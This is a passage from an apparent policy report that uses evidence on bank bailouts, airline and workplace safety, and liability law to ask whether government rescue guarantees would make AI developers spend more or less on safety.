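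Banks with a higher expected probability of rescue were more likely to fall into distress. In the published article, an increase of two standard deviations in the expected probability of rescue raised the yearly probability of distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. In an earlier version, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2011), the effect was somewhat larger, from 6.2% to 9.9%. That version covers 3,517 banks from 1995 to 2006, about 8% of which were in distress in an average year. The expected probability of rescue was 38% for a bank one standard deviation below the average and 89% for a bank one standard deviation above it.

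The capital for these rescues came from insurance funds that the banking associations ran for their members, not from the state, and Dam and Koetter excluded government bailouts from the data. A fund that spends its members' money may be stricter than a finance ministry. The estimate also assumes that every rescued bank would otherwise have closed, and that regional politics affected a bank's risk only through its chance of rescue.

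The associations helped both to declare banks distressed and to rescue them, so a generous association that stepped in early could have recorded more distress among banks that were no riskier than others. Other measures of risk make this less worrying. Banks with better chances of rescue also had more bad loans, and their earnings and capital gave them less protection against insolvency, although their core capital ratios were no lower.

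Dam and Koetter also checked whether supervisors could counteract the effect. Warnings did not change it. Interventions aimed at managers, such as blocking an appointment or limiting a director's powers, cut the probability of distress by about 0.6 percentage points, and fines cut it by slightly less. When risk was measured in other ways, the result for managers disappeared, but the result for fines mostly remained.

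### One reform with opposite results

Until 2001 Germany's public banks, the savings banks and the Landesbanken, had almost a full survival guarantee. Each bank's public owners guaranteed all its debts and had to give it enough capital to stay in business. Savings banks belonged to local governments and lent to households and small firms. The Landesbanken were regional wholesale banks owned by the federal states and the savings banks. They lent to larger companies and sold bonds to investors around the world.

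Private banks complained to the European Commission in December 1999 that the guarantees were illegal state aid. On 17 July 2001 Germany and the Commission agreed to end them, much sooner than anyone had expected, according to *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014). Debt that banks had issued before the agreement stayed guaranteed, as did later debt issued before 19 July 2005 if it fell due by the end of 2015.

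The change to the guarantee came from outside the banks and there was no financial crisis at the time, so a shift in lending after 2001 is easier to attribute to the guarantee.

#### Savings banks lent to safer firms

*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) examined 452 savings banks and about 88,000 of their business customers from 1996 to 2006. It measured risk with the Z-score, which combines figures from a company's accounts, such as profits, sales and debts, into one number. A higher score means bankruptcy is less likely.

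After the announcement the average borrower's score rose by 7.7%, even though Germany went through a recession in 2002 and 2003 and the firms applying for loans were probably getting weaker. The average loan shrank by 17.5%, and the interest margin rose by 0.88 percentage points. The savings banks dropped risky customers and became choosier about new ones, and most of the improvement was among new customers.

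A general change in German banking could have produced the same pattern, so Gropp and colleagues compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee. Measured by distance from insolvency, the savings banks became safer after 2001, while the other banks became riskier. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because some borrowers that the savings banks turned away could have gone to their competitors.

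Savings banks with the riskiest customers before 2001 also improved the most. Gropp and colleagues take this as a sign that the guarantee had encouraged the risk. But groups that start with unusually bad scores tend to drift back towards the average, which could explain part of the improvement. The evidence from the unprotected banks is therefore more convincing.

#### Landesbanken lent to riskier firms

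Fischer and colleagues studied 1,578 loans to German companies between 1997 and 2008, nearly all of them syndicated (made jointly by several banks). A Landesbank was among the lead lenders in about a quarter. Before July 2001, Landesbank borrowers were about as risky as other banks' borrowers. Afterwards they became riskier, and their scores fell by about half a point relative to other banks' borrowers, a large drop on a measure where typical firms score only a few points. The Landesbanken also kept a larger share of each loan, so they were not simply passing the risk on.

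Risk-taking increased most at the banks that lost the most franchise value. Fischer and colleagues measured the loss in franchise value by how far a bank's credit rating dropped once its new debt had no guarantee. The eight Landesbanken in the study lost between two and six notches, and those that lost four or more turned to riskier borrowers than the rest did.

They also borrowed heavily while the guarantee lasted. Bayern LB issued 14 times as much public debt in the four years of the transition as in the two years before it, and Sachsen LB nearly 16 times as much. At a steady pace, each would have issued twice as much. Much of the money apparently went into American mortgage securities and similar assets, held in companies outside the banks' balance sheets. By the end of 2006, Sachsen LB's exposure to such companies was €25 billion, or 37% of its total assets. Bailouts of the Landesbanken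 began in 2007, and another Landesbank took over Sachsen LB in 2008.

Fischer and colleagues interpret all this as gambling by banks with less to lose. The interest rates fit that explanation poorly. A gambling bank should demand a higher return for the extra risk, but the rates the Landesbanken charged fell by about half a percentage point relative to other banks' rates after 2001. The same pattern would appear if banks with too much cheap money cut their rates to win customers. Under either explanation, the guarantee on their new bonds had made the money cheap.

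#### Why the results differ

| | Savings banks | Landesbanken |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Insured deposits | Bonds and other market funding |
| Loss of future profits from the reform | Probably small | Large |
| Chance of a state rescue after 2005 | Lower than before | Still high |
| Borrowers after July 2001 | Safer | Riskier |

The savings banks kept most of the advantages that made them valuable, including deposit insurance for their customers and territories where no other savings bank competed. The Landesbanken had depended on their top credit ratings to borrow cheaply, and their owners could see in 2001 that this advantage would end. But creditors had no reason to monitor how a Landesbank used newly borrowed money, because the state guaranteed repayment until 2015. The reform therefore immediately reduced the profits a Landesbank could expect in the future, but delayed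 scrutiny by its creditors.

Size probably mattered too. The average savings bank, with assets of €1.8 billion, was small enough for a German state to let it close. The Landesbanken stayed in state hands and were far too important to the financial system to be allowed to fail, so an implicit guarantee replaced the explicit one. In the previous section's model, the savings banks' chance of rescue fell while the value of staying in business held up, whereas the Landesbanken still had a high chance of rescue but less value in staying in business. The model therefore predicts more care at the savings banks and less at the Landesbanken, which is what the two studies found.

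This explanation is weakest on what made savings banks more careful. Gropp and colleagues point to pressure from creditors and show that the yields on savings banks' bonds rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points above the risk-free rate around the announcement. But those bonds already existed and kept their guarantee, so investors had little reason to demand a higher yield. Perhaps managers became more careful simply because a savings bank could, for the first time, legally become insolvent.

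The Landesbank study also provides less evidence about how banks behave without a guarantee than its title suggests, because a Landesbank could still issue guaranteed debt for four of the seven years after the announcement. The results describe banks that were about to lose their guarantee and had time to borrow under it first.

### The American capital programme of 2008 and 2009

In October 2008 the US Treasury began buying shares in banks under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), eventually putting about $205 billion into 707 institutions. Banks had to apply, and regulators turned some of them down. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) compares banks that were approved with similar banks that were not. The details here come from the working paper version (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012), which covers 521 listed institutions. Of these, 416 applied and 329 were approved.

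Approved banks lent to riskier customers than rejected banks did, though they did not lend noticeably more. Their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with that of rejected banks. They also bought riskier securities and held fewer safe ones such as Treasury bonds.

The approved banks' official figures still looked better. Their ratio of capital to assets rose by 13.6% relative to rejected banks, partly because the government had just given them capital. Capital rules sort assets into broad classes, and the approved banks mostly moved to riskier assets within a class, a change the rules did not capture. But a measure of default risk based on earnings and capital rose by 21.4%, and the banks' share prices became more volatile.

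Fifty-one banks were approved for federal capital but never took it, and Duchin and Sosyura found that risk rose at these banks about as much as at those that did. The capital alone therefore cannot explain the result. Banks may have taken approval as a sign that the government considered them worth saving, which would make it an implicit guarantee. The approved banks later suffered higher losses on their risky assets, which counts against the explanation that they bought them simply because they were a bargain during the panic.

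Regulators rejected weak applicants, and a weak bank without help may have to cut its risks to survive. The share of high-risk mortgages fell at rejected banks and rose at approved ones, so caution among the rejected banks accounts for some of the gap. To account for this selection, Duchin and Sosyura matched banks by financial condition and also used the banks' connections to politicians on the House finance committees to predict approval. They got similar answers, though they concede that approved banks might have become riskier still without aid. Their main results exclude the 17 largest institutions and cover a short period in the middle of a crisis.

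Capital support did not always have this effect. Duchin and Sosyura describe work by Berger, Bouwman and colleagues on Germany, where supervisors forced capital on the weakest banks and those banks generally took less risk afterwards. Duchin and Sosyura suggest that the banks responded differently because American banks learned from the support that they were healthy or important enough to back, while German banks learned that they were in trouble and that supervisors would be watching them closely.

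#### Risk to the whole system

A bank can become riskier itself while doing less damage to others. *Do Bank Bailouts Reduce or Increase Systemic Risk?* (Berger, Roman and Sedunov, 2017) measured how much each bank contributed to risk in the financial system and found that TARP reduced that contribution. The reduction was largest at larger and safer banks in regions with healthier economies. It came mainly from the added capital, which can absorb losses before they spread.

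This need not contradict Duchin and Sosyura, because the stabilising effect was strongest among large banks and their main sample excludes the very largest. But the evidence for a stabilising effect is mixed. *Bank bailout under TARP in the US* reports no meaningful change in tail risk, the danger of extreme losses. A study by Del Viva and colleagues, described in Esade's *Risky business*, covered a much longer period, 1980 to 2014, and found that bailouts encouraged the rescued institutions to take risks. The claim that rescued banks took more risk has more support than the claim that the system became safer.

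A rescue could also give an AI developer new capital, which would help pay damages after an accident. New capital can cover a bank's losses because they are financial, but after an AI accident it is much less useful against the harm itself, since it cannot undo deaths or recall a stolen model.

### Zombie banks

The American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s shows how a guarantee can affect a company that has already failed. Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money as fixed-rate mortgages of up to thirty years. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than the old mortgages earned, and much of the industry was insolvent with its assets valued at market prices.

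An insolvent company ordinarily closes when its creditors stop lending, but the thrifts' depositors had federal insurance and left their money in place. The insurance fund was too small to pay for mass closures, so regulators relaxed the capital and accounting rules and put off closing thrifts. Congress and several states also allowed thrifts to make riskier loans, many of them on commercial property. The economist Edward Kane called the insolvent thrifts zombies because only the guarantee kept them open.

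A zombie bank might have deposits of $100 and assets worth $90. If it closes today, the owners get nothing and the insurer loses $10. It could instead put everything into a project that has a 20% chance of being worth $120 and will otherwise be worth $70. The project is worth only $80 on average, but the owners keep $20 if it succeeds, so their expected gain is $4, while the insurer's expected loss grows from $10 to $24. A healthy bank would reject this project because its owners would bear most of the loss.

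Insolvent thrifts that stayed open could also grow quickly, because insured depositors would give money to any thrift that offered a slightly higher rate. Fischer and colleagues list Kane's 1989 book among several works that documented increased risk-taking in the savings and loan crisis. Closing the failed thrifts cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

As Keeley's account of the earlier decades implies, deposit insurance alone did not cause the thrift disaster. The damage came when the owners had nothing left to lose, regulators kept the thrifts open, and new laws let them make riskier investments. Fraud and a slump in property prices made the losses worse.

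The lesson for business rescues is that a government can keep a company open without making it worth owning again. Suppose a government keeps extending a nearly worthless AI developer's loans but never reduces its debts. The developer stays open, but its owners gain only if it succeeds spectacularly, so they have little reason to accept a delay for testing. Such a rescue would not produce the rise in safety spending in the worked example above, because that example assumed the rescued company was still worth $100 billion to its owners.

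### How much of this applies to AI

The best reason to take the bank evidence seriously is that the banks reacted to expectations of rescue. Most of the banks in Dam and Koetter's study were healthy and had received no aid, and some of the American banks never took the money. An AI developer's managers can form the same expectations from a remark by a Treasury secretary.

Many safety decisions also resemble lending decisions. A developer knows it is taking more risk when it shortens a test, postpones a security upgrade or releases a model before its investigators have finished. In return, it gets revenue sooner, much as a bank gets a higher interest rate on a riskier loan.

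The American banks improved the ratios that regulators watched while taking extra risk that the ratios did not capture. Published safety scores for AI systems cover a limited list of dangers. A developer that expected a rescue could similarly keep its scores high while cutting back on work that no score covers, such as looking for unfamiliar kinds of failure. This is only an inference, but outsiders would find such a cut hard to see.

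The analogy also has serious problems. A bank chooses among risks that are fairly well understood, and it can check a borrower's accounts before lending, whereas an AI accident may come from something nobody at the company had thought of. If ignorance causes most accidents, the developer's willingness to take risks matters less, although a careless company will probably also spend less on finding out what could go wrong.

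AI developers also differ from banks in how their creditors are exposed to risk. A bank's bondholders lose money when its loans go bad, so a guarantee removes a real check on the bank's lending. An AI accident would mostly hurt outsiders who have no contract with the developer and no influence on its interest rate. The developer's lenders care about such an accident only if it threatens repayment. A loan guarantee might therefore damage safety at an AI developer less than it damages prudence at a bank, because lenders were never watching safety very closely.

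The most important difference is what the guarantee covers. When a bank fails because of bad loans, the rescue covers the risk it chose to take. The equivalent for an AI developer is an accident rescue. The bank studies are therefore much more informative about promises to save a developer from the consequences of its own product than about promises to save it from a fall in demand. For business rescues, the most relevant evidence is the value effect from banking theory and the reverse case of the Landesbanken, which grew careless as their prospects worsened.

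The South Korean programme described earlier may create a similar situation in AI. The state supplies chips to competing teams and eliminates some of them at regular reviews. A team that expects to lose the next review but still has its chips is a little like a Landesbank in 2003, because it has subsidised resources, little time left and a reason to take risks.

#### The size of the effect

Dam and Koetter's estimate also offers a rough check on the model in the previous section. In the model, the remaining chance of an accident is inversely proportional to what the owners would lose. If the owners kept everything in a rescue, raising the probability of rescue from 38% to 89% would multiply the chance of an accident by almost six. If they kept half, the factor would be about 1.5. The German banks' probability of distress rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. The match with the second figure is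 probably a coincidence, since many of these banks were cooperatives without ordinary shareholders, and supervisors could fine them. But the comparison suggests that real guarantees weaken caution less than the most pessimistic rows of the worked example imply.

Even an effect of this size would be almost impossible to detect in AI from accidents alone. A researcher would need about 1,500 company-years with the guarantee and as many without it to distinguish a yearly probability of 6.6% from one of 9.4% with reasonable confidence. Germany had thousands of banks, but with ten large AI developers, half of them guaranteed, collecting the data would take nearly 300 years. Any direct evidence will have to come from what developers spend on safety and how long they test.

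## Whether firms short of money spend less on safety

The bank studies mostly describe companies that took extra risk because someone else would bear the loss. A company can also become less safe because it has no money for maintenance or training. That possibility is the strongest argument that a survival guarantee could raise safety spending, and the best evidence on it comes from airlines, factories and mines.

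### From a cash shortage to an accident

When a company's income falls, it can borrow or sell shares to fill the gap, but outside money usually costs more than its own because lenders and investors know less about the business than its managers do. A company that already has large debts may find no lender and have to cut spending.

Safety spending is easy to cut. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, point out that it pays off slowly, through fewer stoppages and lawsuits, and that serious accidents are too rare for managers to show investors what the money achieved. Companies generally do not track what they spend on safety. Much of the cost is lost working time, since workers in training produce nothing and a faulty machine stands idle until someone repairs it.

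Cuts to safety spending may not lead to an accident until years later. Managers at BP's Texas City refinery, under pressure to cut costs, decided not to replace a worn valve. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed that decision for the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people.

A company's cash, its access to credit and its chance of survival separately affect whether it spends on safety. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million today and will save the company $1.5 million in three years. A company with no cash and no lender cannot pay for it. If the company can borrow at 20% a year, the saving is worth $0.87 million today, so it declines. At 8%, the saving is worth $1.19 million, so it goes ahead. But if a company borrowing at 8% has only a 60% chance of surviving the three years, the expected saving is worth $0.71 million today, and it declines.

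A survival guarantee changes a developer's chance of survival. It may also make borrowing cheaper, if lenders believe it, but it does not by itself give the developer cash. Most research on how firms' finances affect safety uses measures of cash or credit, so it only partly answers whether guarantees reduce investment in safety.

### Airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) with its accidents the following year. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

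This estimate narrowly misses the usual 5% standard of statistical significance. The relationship might also arise because good managers are better at both profits and safety. Rose therefore compared each airline with its own average over the years, which removes lasting differences in management. The estimated relationship became larger and more precise.

The effect was strongest at small airlines, where the same rise in margin was associated with roughly 15 to 20% fewer accidents. Large airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents are so rare that these differences could be chance, and Rose therefore also examined incidents, hazardous events short of an accident. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents. At large airlines, higher profits were associated with slightly more reports.

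Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may watch them more closely. If easier funding is the reason, an AI developer with eager investors should behave like a large airline, and extra money would do little for its safety. If closer oversight is the reason, the comparison is less useful, because no agency inspects AI developers as closely as the FAA inspects airlines.

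Rose's data also cannot show why less profitable airlines had more accidents. The airlines may have lacked money for maintenance, or their owners may have had too little left to lose. A loan would pay for maintenance, but it would not give the owners more reason to be careful.

Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997) separate these explanations a little better in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*. In their theory, more debt can improve safety through its effect on investment or harm it through moral hazard. They found that the investment effect was stronger at financially healthy airlines and moral hazard was stronger at struggling ones. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, debt affected accidents only at airlines with negative equity, meaning they owed more than they owned. As with the insolvent thrifts, a rescue that leaves such a company's debts in place may pay for repairs without giving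 the owners a reason to make them.

A later study does not fit the cash explanation well. According to a Brigham Young University summary, Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Every 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. If a lack of cash were the main danger, the airlines with the worst results should have had the most accidents. Madsen's explanation is that managers close to a financial target let safety slip to reach it, probably without deciding to. A survival guarantee would not remove the pressure to meet quarterly targets.

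Financial trouble may also affect safety by affecting staff. Stamolampros, in *Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance*, found strong associations between US airline safety and most of the economic conditions he examined, which included fuel prices, interest rates and stock market volatility. He considered managers' decisions and the "human factor" as possible explanations. If worried employees make more mistakes, a credible promise that the company will survive could improve safety without changing the safety budget.

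#### Distress and bankruptcy

Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, used lost baggage and late arrivals to measure quality at US airlines in distress (struggling to pay their debts) and in bankruptcy (having gone to court for protection from their creditors). Quality fell when airlines were in distress, but bankruptcy affected it differently. Phillips and Sertsios treat quality as a choice between cash now and revenue later, the same choice as in the worn-valve case.

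The difference between distress and bankruptcy resembles the pattern that Ohlrogge found in water pollution. Both studies suggest that the period before a rescue may be more dangerous than the period after it. If so, a government that intends to help a failing developer would do better to say so early. But court supervision may explain part of the difference, and bankruptcy does not guarantee survival, since a bankrupt company may still close. The findings on lost luggage also may not apply to safety, because passengers notice a missing suitcase at once but rarely see skipped maintenance.

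### Factories and their lenders

Cohn and Wardlaw's injury records cover 25,380 US workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies, from 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. Injuries were not linked to a company's debt in later years, so the cost of the accidents probably did not cause the borrowing.

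The results for cash were weaker. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the relationship disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They therefore looked for events that changed a company's cash for reasons unconnected to its safety.

In three cases, workplace injuries fell when companies received money or rose when they ran short of it. In 2004 Congress let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, and they brought back $312 billion. In 2008 credit markets seized up, and companies with a lot of debt due found it hard to borrow again. Swings in oil prices changed the money available to factories that did not produce oil but belonged to companies that did. The two cases that allowed a test of debt's role suggested a larger effect at more indebted companies.

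Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The actual events changed cash flow by much less. The tax holiday was worth about 28% of a standard deviation, so the measured fall in injuries was only about 2.4%. The oil test covered only 150 workplaces at 19 companies. In the 2008 test, injury rates at the two groups of workplaces were already moving differently before the crisis. Each test is weak, but they involved largely different companies, and it is hard to think of a single hidden cause that would explain all three results.

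In an older study, Filer and Golbe found, by contrast, that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, that the study did not follow the same workplaces over time, and that a company can make a workplace more dangerous without breaking a rule. The last objection matters for AI because there are still few rules for companies to break.

Lenders can also leave a company short of money. Loan contracts contain conditions called covenants, such as a limit on debt, and if a company breaches one, its lender can demand changes or repayment. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) compares companies that narrowly breached such limits with companies that narrowly stayed within them, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. Injuries rose after a breach, especially at companies that had the most trouble raising money.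 The paper's explanation is that creditors push for cost cuts.

Pressure from creditors can make a factory more dangerous, but it tends to make a bank more careful. An AI developer's lenders seem more like a factory's, because they have little reason to monitor safety. A loan guarantee that made these lenders less demanding might therefore improve safety, although it would also let the developer borrow more.

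### Mines in a boom

If lack of money were the main cause of accidents, companies should be safest when business is good. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2022) tested this on American metal mines. World metal prices change for reasons no single mine controls, so the paper used about thirty years of prices for 16 metals to see how mines responded to the changes.

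When the price of a mine's metal rose by 10%, injuries and illnesses per full-time worker rose by about 1.5%, and inspectors found about 1.3% more violations of safety rules. Working hours also rose by 3.3%, but the injury rate is adjusted for the number of workers, so the mines had become more dangerous.

Charles and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of precaution. A higher metal price makes safety equipment easier to afford, which encourages mines to buy it. But it also increases the revenue lost when training or slower work reduces production, which encourages mines to skip training. The second effect was stronger in their data.

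They then separated the effect of having more money from the effect of having more reason to produce. Many mines belong to a company that also mines other metals. If the price of copper rises, the parent company can pass some of the profit to its gold mine, where an hour of training loses no more revenue than before. Injuries fell at mines that received this kind of help, so extra cash did improve safety, but only when it came without a stronger incentive to produce.

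### Cash, credit and certainty of survival

| Study | What changed | What it mostly measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Operating margin | Cash | Fewer accidents when margins were higher, mainly at small airlines |
| Dionne and colleagues | Debt compared with equity | Credit and what owners could lose | Moral hazard dominated at airlines in difficulty |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | Debt, windfalls and shortfalls | Credit and cash | Fewer injuries when money was easier to find |
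| *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* | Breach of a loan condition | Credit | More injuries |
| Charles and colleagues | Metal prices at sister mines | Cash | Fewer injuries |
| Phillips and Sertsios | Distress and bankruptcy | All three together | Worse service in distress |

None of these studies covers a company that became certain to survive while its cash and credit stayed the same. The closest test is the 51 banks in Duchin and Sosyura's sample that were approved for federal capital but never took it. They still became riskier, which doesn't support the idea that feeling safe makes a company careful. Approval may have made it easier for them to borrow, though, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of feeling safe from the effect of easier credit. The banks were also fairly healthy, so they had less to gain from a promise of survival than a company close to failure.

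The measured effects of cash are modest too. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a two-standard-deviation rise in cash flow would cut injuries by roughly 17 to 24%. In Dam and Koetter's study of German banks, a rise of the same relative size in the expected chance of rescue increased distress by 40 to 60%. The comparison is crude, because injuries and bank distress are very different outcomes and the German rescues covered losses from the banks' own lending. Still, anyone who expects relief from financial pressure to outweigh moral hazard has to explain why that relief would have a larger effect in AI. One possible reason is that most of the companies in the injury data were far from failure, and a company about to run out of cash may respond much more strongly.

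#### Pandemic aid

The pandemic looks ideal for studying this, because governments suddenly supported whole industries that had done nothing wrong. American aviation received more than $100 billion in payroll support, loans and other help, according to *COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO. No known study has measured whether the aid made flying safer. A related working paper by Devore, an economist at the University of Oklahoma, examines what happened to airline quality after the support ended.

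The aid also combined all three kinds of relief. Under the payroll programme, airlines received cash to pay their employees and could not furlough them against their will, which kept trained pilots ready to return, according to the pilots' union (ALPA's *How the Unprecedented Payroll Support Program Saved the Airline Industry*). Industry representatives and credit rating agencies said the aid raised confidence, which let aviation companies borrow and sell shares privately (HSToday's *Aviation's post-pandemic recovery on a knife edge*).

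People still disagree about whether the 2020 aid programme ensured the airlines' survival. The chief executive of American Airlines told the Senate that it had saved the industry. The Mercatus Center's *The 2020 Bailouts Left Airlines, the Economy, and the Federal Budget in Worse Shape Than Before*, which opposes the bailouts, calls this claim groundless. It accepts that American, and perhaps United, risked Chapter 11, the US court process for reorganising a company. Airlines commonly keep flying during Chapter 11, so the aid may have done more to protect shareholders than to keep the airlines in existence.

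Even the airlines' cost cuts are hard to interpret. The airlines retired older aircraft early to save on maintenance and encouraged employees to retire. Rose counts newer aircraft and experienced staff as safety investments, so retiring the aircraft probably helped safety, while encouraging employees to retire may have harmed it.

Loans to small businesses provide no cleaner test of whether money improves safety. The Paycheck Protection Program lent businesses money that the government could later forgive. In *Paycheck Protection Program Loan Forgiveness*, Sokol and Fonte (2021) warned their clients that borrowers had to certify that they followed federal workplace safety rules for the life of the loan. If injuries fell at these businesses, either the money or the safety condition could be responsible. The program is a useful precedent for governments designing aid to AI developers, because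 they can also attach a safety condition to the money.

### What an AI developer would do with more money

The argument for guarantees assumes that a developer wants to spend more on safety and cannot afford to. A developer may instead have plenty of money and prefer to spend it on computing power. The earlier model can show the difference with one addition. Let k be what a dollar would be worth to the company in its best other use. The company now stops spending on safety when the last dollar saves k dollars, which gives

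s* = c · ln(p₀·L / (c·k))

The earlier calculations assumed that k is 1. If k is 1.5, the company in the worked example spends $1.39 billion on safety without a guarantee, instead of $1.79 billion, and its chance of a ruinous accident is 2.5% instead of 1.7%.

If k is high because the developer is short of cash and needs every dollar for wages and electricity, new money meets those needs, k falls back to 1, and safety spending returns to $1.79 billion. Suppose instead that k is high because every dollar spent on chips brings in $1.50, and that this return hardly falls as the developer buys more. New money then goes entirely to chips, and safety spending stays at $1.39 billion whether investors provide another $1 billion or another $50 billion.

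Certainty of survival could still raise safety spending at the developer that wants many chips. If the state is certain to rescue it from business failure, its owners have more to lose in an accident, and safety spending rises to $1.90 billion as long as k stays at 1.5. But chips are also an investment in the future, and a developer that is sure to survive may value them more. If the guarantee raises k to 2.5, safety spending falls back to $1.39 billion, and the guarantee adds only computing power.

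Factories and airlines also had their own reasons to want fewer accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury cost a company about $99,000, though they advise caution with the figure. Cash let companies make safety investments that would have paid for themselves. But much of the harm that AI could do would fall on people who never dealt with the developer, and extra cash gives the developer no new reason to protect them.

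#### How to tell the two cases apart

Judging by the evidence from mines, the best test is how a developer spends money unrelated to demand for its AI, such as profits from a parent company's advertising business. If lack of cash was limiting its spending on safety, the developer should hire more safety staff and test for longer. If it spends nearly all the money on chips, cash was probably not the problem. A jump in demand for the developer's own models is a poor test because it brings in money but also makes every week of delay more expensive.

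The timing of cuts to safety work also helps identify their cause. A developer short of money would be expected to make cuts when its funding runs low and reverse them after the next round of investment. If it shortens its tests when a rival releases a new model, while its own funding is steady, the pressure comes from competition, and a promise of rescue would not relieve it.

Lack of money limits some precautions more than others, as with training and equipment in a mine. Money can pay for security hardware and outside testers, but it cannot recover the two months a developer loses by delaying the release of a finished model. If a safety team has unfilled posts and no budget for salaries, the developer is probably short of cash. If the team's salaries are funded but it waits months for chips that the company is using to train its next model, the company has chosen to put that model first.

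The share of new money that goes to safety is a better measure than total safety spending, which can mislead. If a developer's budget grows from $10 billion to $30 billion and its safety spending grows from $500 million to $700 million, the company can truthfully announce a 40% increase in safety spending. Yet only 1% of the new money went to safety, compared with 5% of the old budget. That share also needs to be weighed against how much more dangerous the new models are.

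To isolate the effect of a survival guarantee, a researcher would have to compare a developer's safety spending before and after it received a credible guarantee but no money, while its borrowing costs stayed about the same. Lenders would probably react to the guarantee within hours, so the best developer to study would be one with little debt and no immediate need to borrow.

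## Who pays after an accident

After an accident, a government has to decide whether the company stays open and whether the company must pay the people it harmed. These decisions are separate, since a company can survive and spend decades paying claims, or close even after the law has spared it from most of them. A promise that a developer will survive therefore does not determine how much its owners would lose if its product did great harm.

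### Harm larger than the company

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed companies that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. He found that a company with $50 billion in assets takes the same care to avoid causing $500 billion in harm as it would to avoid causing $50 billion.

The earlier model shows how large the gap can be. Suppose again that the chance of a ruinous accident is 10% without precautions and that c is $1 billion. A company that can lose at most $50 billion spends $1.61 billion on safety, which leaves a 2% chance of an accident. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would spend $3.91 billion and reduce the chance to 0.2%. The additional $2.3 billion would prevent $9 billion in expected harm.

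Shavell also showed that negligence can work better than strict liability when a company's assets are limited. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it owes nothing if it took the care the law requires. If the law in this example requires $3.91 billion of precautions, any company with more than about $184 billion would comply. Strict liability would produce the same care only in a company with $500 billion. But to apply negligence, a court would have to know what proper care was, and nobody has settled that for the most capable AI systems.

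Borrowing makes the problem worse. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as chips, collect from those assets before accident victims do. If the company with $50 billion in assets has borrowed $40 billion against them, its owners have only $10 billion to lose, and in the model they spend nothing on safety. A loan guarantee that encourages a developer to borrow more could therefore reduce its spending on safety, even if the state never promises to help after an accident.

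Limited assets can also lead to too much care, as T. Randolph Beard found in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990). In his model, money spent on precautions is no longer available to compensate victims. Suppose a company has $100 million and a 50% chance of an accident that does $105 million of harm. A $10 million precaution would cut the chance to 41%, which prevents $9.45 million of expected harm, less than the precaution costs. But the owners would still buy it, because they expect to keep $53.1 million with it and $50 million without it. They come out ahead because, if the accident happens anyway, the $10 million comes out of what the victims would have received.

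This effect is large only when an accident is likely and the harm is not much greater than the company's assets. For the AI company above, Beard's adjustment changes safety spending by only about $10 million. His result is a good reason not to assume that every company with limited assets is careless, but it offers little reassurance about rare accidents that cause harm ten times the company's assets.

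Whether an AI developer is judgment-proof depends on how costly the accident is. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion worldwide and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic at roughly $16 trillion in the United States alone. A developer with $50 billion could pay for another NotPetya, but no company could pay for another pandemic. A high market value also overstates what a developer could pay victims, because much of it reflects profits that investors expect in the future, and an accident could quickly end that expectation.

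Insurance could fill part of the gap, but Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough of it. They may also not want enough because, as Shavell pointed out, a company gains little by insuring against losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

### Nuclear power

The US Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Companies were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the whole risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners bought $60 million of private insurance, the government promised to cover up to $500 million more, and the law capped liability at the total. In 1975 Congress began to replace the federal money with payments from the industry, and in 2024 it extended the act through 2065.

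| Part of the harm | Who pays | Current amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | The plant's private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Next $15.8 billion or so | The owners of all covered reactors, after the accident | Up to about $166 million per reactor |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody automatically | Congress promises to consider further compensation |

For each reactor, owners pay up to about $158 million plus a 5% surcharge for claims and legal costs. They pay this in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year per reactor. The total assumes about 95 reactors.

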